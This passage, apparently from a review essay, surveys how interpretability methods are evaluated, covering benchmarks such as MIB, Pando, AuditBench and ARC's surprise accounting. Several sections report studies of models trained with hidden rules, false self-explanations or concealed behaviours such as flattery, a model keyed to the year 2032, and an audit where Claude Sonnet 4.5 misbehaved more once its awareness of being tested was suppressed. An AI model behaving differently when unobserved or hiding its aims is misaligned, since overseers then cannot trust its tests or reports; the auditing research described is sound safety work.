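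The MIB benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the digit it carries when it adds two numbers. Orgad and colleagues note that researchers previously had no way to compare methods on either problem. In the circuit track, the best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. In the other track, the best method was trained to find the chosen quantity, and SAE features did no better than the model's raw activations. Different methods competed in the two tracks, so the benchmark can't show whether a ranking reverses between them. Both tracks also test whether a method finds the right parts of the network, which is closer to testing faithfulness than to testing performance on an end-task, because an engineer who has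 located a circuit still has to use it for something.

### Predicting a model with a hidden rule

Prompting does well in AxBench partly because the model cooperates. People who audit a model for hidden aims can't rely on this. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, therefore controlled how truthfully the models explained themselves. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, a decision tree that used one to four of the ten fields in each input. For example, some models decided whether to violate a safety policy, under a rule that might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk.

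A third of the models also learned to state their true rule, a third to state a false rule based on other fields, and a third to give no explanation. For each model, one language model saw ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with extra information, and guessed the rule. A second language model used that guess to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly. The logit lens translates activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant of the gradient that changes how the calculation passes back through the network.

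| Information available | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
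| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of roughly two points either way. The model's own explanation did at least as well as any internal method when it was true, and worse than no explanation when it was false. An auditor who doesn't know whether her model's explanation is true would do better with RelP, which improved on the examples alone in all three columns. SAE features and the logit lens made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues write that every internal method except the two based on gradients stayed within about one point of the examples alone, but the table shows circuit tracing 1.7 points worse in the first column and 2.3 points worse in the second.

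A proposition in the paper limits what any internal method can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the internal information, and *Y* the model's answer to a new input *X*. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy from adding *W* is at most

√( ½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) ),

where *I* measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* to someone who already has the rest. If the model's own explanation gives the full rule, *W* has nothing left to reveal and the gain is zero. This resembles the result by Guo and colleagues that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation she could have worked out herself. Here she often couldn't have worked it out, because ten examples leave many possible rules open, and the internal information depends on the rule that the model actually learned.

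Knowing the form of a rule can partly substitute for access to a model's internals. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that was given only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It searched for trees that fitted the examples and took a vote among them on each new input. Without any access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, which is about as good as the gradient and, in the last column, almost as good as RelP. An auditor of an ordinary language model wouldn't know the form of the rule so exactly, but the result shows how much the apparent value of an internal method depends on the method it is compared with.

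The metric also affects how large that value looks. When the rule used four fields, RelP raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8% for models without explanations. But the F1 score for naming the rule's fields, which penalises both missing fields and wrongly included ones, rose from 34.0% to 56.7%. A tree with four fields contains fifteen tests, so someone can know which fields matter and still get many predictions wrong. An auditor who only needs to know whether oversight affects a model's decisions gains much more from RelP than one who has to predict each decision.

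To find out why most methods failed, the researchers took the models that decided whether to buy a car and measured what each method's scores for the fields depended on. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% in the gradient's, and at most 2% in the other methods'. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which field was being scored (47% of the variation), regardless of the rule. A feature for colour can respond whenever the input mentions a colour, even if colour has no effect on the decision. The auditor could read such a feature easily, but would learn from it only what she can already see in the input.

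Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This is probably too strong a claim about SAEs, because the researchers took theirs from a public collection for Gemma models, and these may have missed whatever the later training added. A language model also had to turn each method's output into a rule, and may have done this better for some methods than for others. But a coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways of using the available information, including SAE features, and improved on RelP by only one or two points, which suggests that better presentation alone wouldn't help much.

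The ranking was quite stable within the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues found no important differences between buying cars, choosing films and violating policies, and the order of the methods stayed consistent whether the predictor had 3 examples or 50, though the gaps between methods changed. For models without explanations, RelP beat the gradient by 3.9 points on cars but by only 0.8 on the other two subjects together. With three examples, it beat the examples alone by about ten points, roughly twice its lead with ten examples. A researcher choosing a method for a fourth subject of the same kind could reasonably rely on these results. But all the subjects used the same ten-field format, kind of rule and end-task, so we can't infer from these results whether the ranking would hold on a different task.

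### From a useful tool to a successful audit

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a whole audit as the end-task. The researchers trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI, and not to admit it when asked. A language-model agent then tried to identify each model's behaviour by questioning the model and using whatever tools the researchers had given the agent.

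Some tools that did well when the researchers tested them alone did not make the agent more successful. The agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals, particularly those that used a second language model to write varied prompts for the model under audit. Tools that used the model's internals could help, but less.

Testing a tool on its own and testing it with an agent using it are different settings in the first section's sense, even if both concern the same hidden behaviour. An agent may hardly use a tool that produces good evidence, or may fail to pick out the good evidence from pages of irrelevant output. A tool also adds nothing if it repeats what the agent could learn by asking a few questions. A ranking of tools by how they perform on their own would therefore be a poor guide to which tool to give the agent, and a ranking for this agent might not hold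 for a human auditor who has a month.

Guo and colleagues demonstrate their measures of value on a similar problem. The explanation consists of SAE features, and the decision is about how someone trained a language model. They used a language model in place of human judges. A language model is a legitimate recipient if programs will do the auditing, but this test can't show what the features are worth to people, who may read a long list of labels more slowly and notice an odd one sooner.

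### How stable are the scores for feature labels?

Fully auditing every new SAE would take a lot of resources, so researchers usually score the labels of its features by automated simulatability. One language model writes each label from texts that activate the feature, and another predicts the feature's activity from the label.

van der Ben and colleagues tested whether such scores are stable enough to compare SAEs from different papers. They used SAEs from two language models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 8 billion, and four existing scores. Simulation compares predicted with actual activity word by word. Detection asks which texts activate the feature, and fuzzing asks whether marked words within a text do. Purity measures whether high activity occurs only with the concept in the label. For each score, the researchers varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples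 from it, the language model that wrote the label, and the label's wording. They also compared three designs of SAE.

Together, these four choices accounted for more of the variation in every score than the design of the SAE did. This comparison is slightly unfair because it sets four sources of variation against one, but a single choice often accounted for more than the design. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The design mattered most for detection on the larger model, where it accounted for 11% of the variation and the collection of texts for 50%.

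The researchers also measured how far a score reflects lasting differences between features, using the ratio

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature).

A ratio of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. When only the random draw changed, the ratio for simulation was about zero on both models. The ten features that scored highest on simulation, detection or purity in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. So a researcher who picks the ten best-labelled features for further study would get a mostly different ten by repeating the procedure.

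Rewording the label, by contrast, changed the simulation and detection scores very little, with ratios between 0.82 and 0.93. On the larger model, detection was also fairly stable when a different language model wrote the labels (0.85). Averages over all features moved little too. On the smaller model, for example, average detection scores lay between 0.655 and 0.688 for all four collections of texts. These averages are still a poor basis for ranking SAE designs, because the differences between designs were mostly small and didn't favour the same design on every score. The largest difference on the smaller model was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation, and the same two designs had almost the same fuzzing score.

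Some of the variation may be real. A feature that responds to computer code will score poorly on Wikipedia articles, and whether this should count against it depends on what someone wants to use it for. But that can't explain why scores also changed between two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features at a time, and they don't claim that their result holds everywhere. They tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure anything useful. They recommend that papers report the texts, the number of draws, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. Standardizing these choices would make scores comparable, though other reasonable choices might still give a different order.

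### Which text did the model use?

People often give a language model a document and ask a question about it. The model may answer from the document or from what it learned in training, and highlighting the most important words might show which it used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested this with documents that contradict what the model has learned. For example, a document says that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. The model used the document if it answers "Ankara" and its memory if it answers "Newport".

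The study covered five language models with up to seven billion parameters, four sets of questions and four highlighting methods. The first two methods were occlusion, applied to one word or part of a word at a time, and Integrated Gradients, both discussed in the section on theorems. The third highlights what one influential part of the last layer attends to. The researchers' own method, MechLight, searches the whole network for the part that most favours the model's answer over the alternative, then highlights what that part attends to.

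With one contradictory document, occlusion was better than Integrated Gradients for telling whether the model had used the document, but worse for finding where in it the answer stood. Occlusion's scores for the five most important words removed about 20% of the uncertainty over whether the model had used the document. MechLight's removed about 17%, and those from Integrated Gradients and the attention method removed about 9% each. To measure how well each method located the answer, the researchers took the reciprocal of the answer's place in its ranking, so that first place scores 1 and second place ½. The median score was 0.35 for MechLight, 0.31 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for occlusion. MechLight was first or second for both questions.

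Which method looked better could also depend on where the answer was, because the methods favoured different positions. When the model received two long documents, occlusion and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one.

Sun and colleagues call the weak results for Integrated Gradients and attention surprising because both score high on faithfulness tests that remove the highlighted words or keep only those. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise concludes that highlighted words are not necessarily good indicators of which information a model used, despite their high faithfulness. But in the earlier paper, Sun and colleagues also see a possible link between faithfulness and usefulness, since occlusion is often among the most faithful methods and did better on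 this question. The two observations are compatible because a higher faithfulness score may make a useful explanation more likely without guaranteeing one. That relation would be too weak for someone to choose a method by its score.

In these tests, though, a reader who knew both the document's answer and the answer from the model's memory could tell which source the model had used without highlights, because the researchers had made sure the two answers differed. MechLight even requires both answers as input. Highlights would be more valuable when the document and the model's memory agree, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a way to establish the correct explanation in that case. The study therefore shows whether the highlights contain the relevant information, but not how much they would help someone checking a real answer.

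### An automated ranking that people confirmed

Automated scores can agree with people's judgements. The best evidence among the studies here comes from networks that classify images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of labelling neurons, the individual units of such a network. People recruited online marked which images contained the concept named in a label. The researchers calculated the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activity, so a good label had to fit weak and absent activity as well as the strongest. They compared the results with an automated score, for which another model marked the images.

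The study covered 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Checking every image would have cost an estimated $108,000. The researchers reduced the cost to $720 by concentrating on the most informative images and correcting for careless answers. The human scores in this table don't use the automated model's output to correct people's answers.

| Labelling method | ResNet-50, automated | ResNet-50, people | ViT, automated | ViT, people |
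|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

For the ViT, human judgments and the automated score ranked all five methods in the same order. For ResNet-50, the best and worst methods were the same in both rankings, but Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second. This may be chance, because its lead over CLIP-Dissect was smaller than the standard error of either score. If the automated model's opinion is also used to correct the answers, Describe-and-Dissect comes third. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order remained stable and that the automated score is reliable, which is a fair summary of most of the table.

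This contrasts with the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found, but they compared single features and SAE designs that were much more alike than the labelling methods compared here, some of which differed by a factor of two. A noisy score can still separate methods that are far apart. The order did change between the two networks, with MAIA last for ResNet-50 and third for the ViT, but Linear Explanations always came first.

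The agreement is also limited evidence that the labels are useful. Both scores measure how well a label fits a neuron's activity, one using people's marks and the other using a program's. Their agreement is a good reason to replace the expensive human score with the cheap automated one, but neither score tests whether the best-fitting label would help an engineer find a fault. The people were also not experts, and the researchers warn that such a test might favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge.

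### Actionability

Results like these have led Orgad and colleagues to propose that the field judge work by its actionability. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide *actions* toward non-interpretability objectives". An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. A better method for finding circuits is actionable if someone repairs a model because of a circuit found with it, but not if its only use is to find more circuits.

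Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work describes the action, from "this could inform safety research" at the low end to instructions an engineer could follow at the high end. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that proposes a precise but untested repair is high on concreteness and low on validation.

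Their checklist asks researchers to define a specific problem, identify who will act on the findings, and say what decision the findings make possible. Researchers should then carry out the action themselves where they can, and test it on large models and realistic data. A successful method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting, work across models, leave unrelated abilities intact, and give explanations its audience can use. The first few steps name the context and the end-task, and prompting serves as the comparison method. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers have been "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another.

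RelP in Pando would pass some of these tests. It has a clear purpose and works better than the examples alone, but only on a small model with artificial rules. When the model's explanations are true, RelP does no better than asking the model.

Some researchers defend interpretability as basic science, whose uses nobody can predict. Orgad and colleagues accept such work and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Other researchers regard safety as the only goal that matters, and worry that insights that improve models' performance could do harm. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance, though they don't say how to compare work that improves one at the expense of the other.

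The last objection is that interpretability may not be useful enough. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives, but reply that the field is young and some work has already had results. For example, researchers found new chess concepts inside the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Findings about how language models copy earlier patterns in a text also influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of network. The chess example is stronger because one can test whether players improve. It is hard to establish whether Mamba's designers would have made the same choice without the earlier findings, but the definition depends on it.

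By itself, the definition also doesn't require an explanation to be true. Random highlights can change people's decisions, and even improve them, as the previous section described. Orgad and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a further criterion, which researchers can check by changing the identified parts of a model and seeing whether the predicted effect follows. They also note that a faithful explanation may be too hard to understand to influence anybody. Actionability thus supplements measures like faithfulness rather than replacing them.

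### The pragmatic position

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal. It was written by members of the Google DeepMind team that had reported the negative results on SAEs. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer language models, or work out in detail how they compute their answers. It now proposes starting from a specific problem in making advanced AI safe and measuring progress on a proxy task, a smaller test that is relevant to the problem and that researchers can run soon. It also proposes that researchers try the simplest method first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and use more elaborate methods only when simple ones fail.

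One of its examples is an audit at Anthropic. A language model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from treating the tests as tests, and it then misbehaved somewhat more often. The method was simple, and it showed the auditors something about the model's behaviour that its ordinary answers hadn't, without requiring a full account of how the model works.

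Both positions call for naming a problem and comparing internal methods with simpler ones. Orgad and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues among those who treat safety as the only goal, but they would also credit a method that only made a model more accurate. The pragmatic position puts more weight on proxy tasks because many of the problems it addresses concern future models, so nobody can run the final test yet.

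This makes the choice of proxy crucial. Testing each tool alone would have been a sensible proxy for choosing AuditBench tools, with a named purpose and a measurable result, yet it would have selected some tools that didn't help the agent. Naming a task removes one source of error, but results on a proxy carry over to the real problem only if the methods rank in the same order on both. Checking this requires running at least a few of the methods on the harder task.

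## Explanations for purposes that cannot be stated in advance

A proxy task has to stand for some purpose, but often nobody can fully state that purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim did much to establish that researchers should judge explanations by their end-tasks. They also argued that people need explanations mainly when they cannot completely state what they want from a model. If both points are right, naming a task is hardest in the cases where explanations matter most.

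### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap in such a goal *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position from several sensors is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and calculate with it. Incompleteness produces errors of unknown size because people have left something relevant out of the problem. In the loan example, the 14% chance of default expresses uncertainty. If the bank's formula for a good decision leaves out the harm a loan does to someone who can't afford it, no probability in the model reflects that omission. In decision-theoretic terms, uncertainty means not knowing which of the listed states is true, while incompleteness means that a state or part of the utility function is missing.

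They give five situations in which this happens:

- Scientific understanding: a researcher wants knowledge, and nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is.
- Safety: nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or be sure of recognising every bad output.
- Ethics: a notion of fairness may be too abstract to write into a system, and there may be biases nobody considered. Developers don't set out to build gender-biased representations of words, for example, but may find the bias in the data afterwards.
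- Mismatched objectives: the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.
- Trade-offs: people may have specified two goals fully, such as privacy and accurate prediction, without knowing how much of one they must give up for the other.

Sorting post by postal code needs no explanation, because mistakes do little harm or long experience has shown that the system works.

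Incompleteness also comes in degrees. Trade-offs are among the milder cases, and a worst-case analysis over many decisions can deal with some of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a similar range for self-driving cars. An engineer has a complete end-task if she wants to check whether any of a list of sensor readings would make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres. Her task is incomplete if she wants to check safe urban driving in general, without a full list of scenarios, or if she is just curious about how the car makes decisions.

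### Whether to pursue the end directly

If a bank can specify an end-task completely, it could build a system that optimises for that task and do without explanations, but if it can't, it seems to have nothing to measure explanations against.

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) concludes that people should pursue their ends directly where they can. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a given technical property defines it correctly. People often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and the best solution may look nothing like an interpretation of the algorithm. Anyone who treats lack of interpretability as the problem will overlook such solutions. As Buchholz summarises the view, words like "explainability" and "transparency"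 only hide the real goals.

A bank worried about discrimination could follow this advice by comparing approval rates between groups and searching for a model that narrows the gap, without explaining how any of the models work. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also starts from purposes. He argues that opaque models are a problem in medicine insofar as they make it harder to ensure that a model generalises or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He then considers alternatives to explanation methods, including reliabilism, which roughly means trusting a model because it has proved reliable.

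Krishnan's argument supports the weak claim, that a score for an explanation means little until someone says what the explanation is for. It also gives some support to the strong claim, because it denies that "interpretable" has any precise meaning of its own. But it implies that people who have stated their purpose may find they don't need an explanation.

That isn't true of every end-task. The refused applicant's goal of getting a loan within a year is easy to state and measure, but the bank can't optimise it for her, because she has to pay off her debts herself. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy may know things about her patient that are missing from the model's inputs, so a system that replaced her would lose that information. When a person carries out the task, an explanation can be part of the most direct way to do it.

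The puzzle is more serious when people want to check a model for problems they haven't thought of. Krishnan recommends talking about ends only where possible, which is compatible with the reply that we can pursue an end directly only as far as we can state it. A bank that tests for differences by sex and race won't discover that its model penalises people who were recently in hospital, but someone who sees what the model relies on might notice. However, incompleteness means only that people need some way to find unexpected problems. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one such way, but the bank could also study complaints or pay outsiders to look for faults. To find out whether explanations work better than these alternatives, we still need a way to score them.

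### Tests as samples of a purpose

Schools regularly measure things they can't fully specify. Nobody can list everything that counts as knowing the history of France, but forty exam questions can sample the subject well enough to give a fair estimate of how much a student knows. Researchers can test explanations in the same way, by hiding a fault in a model and seeing whether people with the explanation find it. The researchers know what the fault is, so they can tell participants just to look for problems and still mark their answers. AuditBench, which has 14 hidden behaviours, works roughly like this, although its auditor is a language model.

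If the hidden faults are a random sample of the faults that matter, we can calculate how far to trust the score. For a method that finds a share *p* of all faults, the share it finds in a sample of *n* has a standard error of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

If *p* is 0.6, the standard error is 13 percentage points for 14 faults and 5 points for 100. But while a history examiner has a syllabus to draw from, nobody has a complete list of faults, so researchers can plant only the ones they think of. The standard error measures uncertainty. It doesn't measure the incompleteness that comes from overlooking a kind of fault, and adding more familiar faults to the test doesn't reduce that incompleteness.

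Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted simplified experiments to "maintain the essence of the target application", but left open which features make up that essence. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers should ask whether success on a proxy task would convince them that they had made progress towards their goal. The Google DeepMind team behind it judges its own early work on SAEs harshly by this standard. In 2024 the team found designs with a lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but couldn't tell what a lower but nonzero error meant for what SAEs can do.

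A test can also mislead because the model detects that it is being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% in the usual tests to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

Even a good test gets worse with use, as researchers tune their methods to it. In the crudest case, a method could print the same list of 14 known behaviours for every model, which would help an auditor pass the test but not find a fifteenth behaviour. The problem can also arise without cheating. Suppose auditors have to say whether each of 14 models has a fault, half of the models do, and 20 research groups submit methods that are no better than tossing a coin. Each method has a 2.9% chance of getting at least 11 models right, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 20 will. Other researchers might then adopt the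 winning method because of a score it got by luck.

Researchers can have somebody else plant new faults after the methods are finished, just as schools write new exam questions every year and keep them secret. This doesn't help if the new faults are all of the same narrow kind. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that judging interpretability by metrics selects whatever scores well enough, which may not be what produces understanding. That is a reason to use a wider range of tests, but it doesn't show how to recognise understanding without tests.

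The exam analogy doesn't undermine the weak claim, because a score still means little until we know what the questions are a sample of. It doesn't undermine the middle claim, that no single ranking holds for all tasks, since two methods can rank differently on different kinds of fault. Its effect on the strong claim is less clear. We usually think a student can answer the questions because she knows the subject, which suggests that her knowledge is more than her answers. A defender of the strong claim could reply that knowing a subject just means being able to answer the whole range of questions about it, including those nobody has written yet. But then calling a model interpretable means that people can do an open-ended range of things with it. That is much weaker than saying they can do some particular thing, and it allows a model to be interpretable for purposes nobody has named.

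### Research without a use in view

Research that starts from curiosity has no stated purpose to sample. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends such research in reply to the pragmatic position, using the example of Galileo. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano in Venice were making lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for telescopes, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary after he showed it distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then turned his telescope from ships to the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter, which supported Copernicus's view of the planets. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives researchers a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart to study what thinking is.

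The story shows that a quality that matters for a known use can also matter for an unforeseen one. If the Senate had ranked telescopes by how early they revealed a ship, it would have favoured clear glass and high magnification, which also help in observing Jupiter. It might have rejected a telescope that turned the image upside down, though this bothers a lookout much more than an astronomer. So general properties can be worth measuring before anyone knows what an instrument will be used for, which counts against the strong claim. But the ranking of two telescopes can still depend on the use, which supports the middle claim.

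One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the post. The correction brings curiosity closer to having an end-task. Galileo wanted to decide between two accounts of the planets and could tell whether an observation helped, although he couldn't have said beforehand which one would.

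Stories like this also leave out the curious people who found nothing, but they are still a good reason not to demand a use before research begins. A comment on the pragmatic proposal points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recalls that generating natural language used to be a niche topic and now practically defines AI. Neither example is a reason to exempt results from later testing. The pragmatic position also has room for curiosity, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends setting a time limit on open-ended exploration and then checking the findings with a proxy task.

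### Failures nobody has listed

Safety researchers have a more urgent reason to study models without a fixed list of questions. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who didn't think to give it that date could try millions of prompts without seeing anything wrong.

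*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets standards for three situations, depending on how much people know about what they are looking for. If they have already seen a model do something wrong, they need *falsifiable* claims about the cause, which an experiment could prove wrong. If the outputs look fine but may result from faulty reasoning, they need *reproducible* claims that hold up on other inputs. If they have no particular failure in mind, they need *predictive* claims about where the model is likely to go wrong.

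In one example, a model translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish, where it has to choose a gender, and it makes the doctor male. Suppose one neuron causes this choice, and in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model is inferring gender from profession, or it might respond to men, in which case its role doesn't imply any bias. To find out which, researchers need sentences unlike the training data, such as ones about female doctors or male nurses.

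Researchers can apply these standards without saying who will use the results, just as they can check whether a loan model ignores surnames without knowing who is asking. This is probably the best argument against the strong claim. But current methods often fall short of the standards. Lee and colleagues note that changing a single SAE feature can affect several behaviours, and that a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over to web text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that the field has no general logic for inferring mechanisms from such results.

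This argument does not refute the weak claim. A claim that a certain neuron responds to commas could be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive but useful to no one. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* also warns that true insights are not necessarily useful.

The predictive standard suggests a way to score methods on failures nobody has listed. Each method could propose 100 inputs on which the model will fail, and researchers could run the model and count the failures that were previously unknown. They would give a simple baseline, such as asking another language model for difficult inputs, the same number of attempts. This requires somebody to recognise a failure when it occurs, so it wouldn't work for the sentence about the doctor, where the translation is acceptable Spanish however the model arrived at it.

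### Surprise accounting

ARC has tried to score explanations without a user or an application. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by Hilton, begins with why it is difficult to prove that a network will behave well. A proof has to cover every way the network's parts could interact, which ARC considers unworkable for large networks. The post instead proposes *heuristic explanations*, which give a best guess by assuming that a network has no structure except what somebody has pointed out. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it.

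The score for a heuristic explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first term measures the assumptions about the network needed for the explanation, the second measures what the explanation does not determine, and a lower total is better.

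Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. Its two halves process the same inputs through AND gates, which output TRUE if both of their inputs are true, and OR gates, which output TRUE if at least one is. NOT gates reverse some of the signals, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
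|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, for a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. Specifying the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and raises the probability of TRUE only to 78%, which reduces the surprise by barely more than the 15 bits added. Matching the seven pairs of AND and OR gates takes seven more bits and shows that the two halves always give opposite outputs. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the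 final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

The 23-bit explanation has the lowest total no matter who receives it. But the ranking still depends on what we want to explain, so the middle claim holds here too. Suppose an engineer asks why the top half outputs TRUE for a particular input. The 23-bit explanation shows only that the two halves disagree, so it doesn't answer her question. A description of the gates in the top half would answer it, but wouldn't explain why the whole circuit always outputs TRUE.

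People often choose what to explain because of a purpose. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a reader asked where the statement to be explained would come from with a real model. The author suggested testing the model on random inputs, then explaining why it does something bad less than once in a million times. This requires somebody to say what counts as bad. He also suggested explaining the model's overall error during training, which doesn't require a named use but might miss rare behaviour that hardly affects the error.

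The bit counts also depend on an assumption about which gates are likely. The OR gate takes one bit because the author assumes that every gate is either an AND or an OR, with equal probability. If all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely, the OR would take four bits. The author conceded that the assumption was somewhat arbitrary and that the underlying problem was unresolved. The assumption resembles a recipient's prior knowledge, so surprise accounting still depends on some context, even though it leaves out the end-task.

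*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, describes another way the need to name a purpose might return. Some facts about a language model have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If facts like this can be included in an explanation as assumptions, then the fact that the model behaves well when asked might be included the same way, though this is what safety researchers want explained. The author thought ARC would therefore have to decide how important it was to explain each fact. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that this was no longer necessary, because ARC now wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that helps an algorithm answer typical questions about the network.

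This is a mathematical version of the exam. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation that had to answer only one question could just contain the answer, so ARC requires the explanation to work for questions drawn at random. Somebody has to choose how to draw the questions, but doesn't need a use for the answers. If this works, it will be further evidence that an explanation can be good in general, contrary to the strong claim. A defender of the strong claim could object that the approach has little to do with interpretability, since ARC accepts that people may find the explanation as incomprehensible as the network.

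ARC's change of direction in 2025 favours the weak claim. ARC adopted the goal of estimating a network's average output better than one could by running the network on random inputs, partly because this goal was more directly tied to useful applications. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the catastrophe requires all three, and that they are independent, can estimate its probability, 10⁻¹⁸, from about three million samples instead of about 10¹⁸. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats random sampling, but only for untrained wide networks with random weights.

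An ARC researcher later described the plan as estimating a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, then training the model to reduce it. This is close to Krishnan's advice to pursue the end directly. The plan requires a mathematical definition of which behaviour to reward, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work. If that definition leaves out some kind of catastrophe, the estimate will omit it too, however well the explanation describes the network.

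## Comparing methods across settings

Suppose an engineer at the bank suspects that missing account histories entered the loan model's training data as zeros. She wants an explanation method that will help her check, and she finds a careful experiment in which LIME helped people more than SHAP. The participants answered a different question about a different model, so she has to decide whether the result applies to her case.

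In a survey in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 46.5% of respondents had picked an explanation method because it was popular. About a fifth had not known which method to pick, and 41.9% had not known how to check an explanation's quality. These percentages are rough, as they are consistent with a sample of only 43 people.

Whether a result carries over depends on how much the gap between the methods changes. If method A leads method B by *D* points in the tested setting and by *D′* points in the new one, A is certain to stay ahead whenever

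|*D′* − *D*| < *D*.

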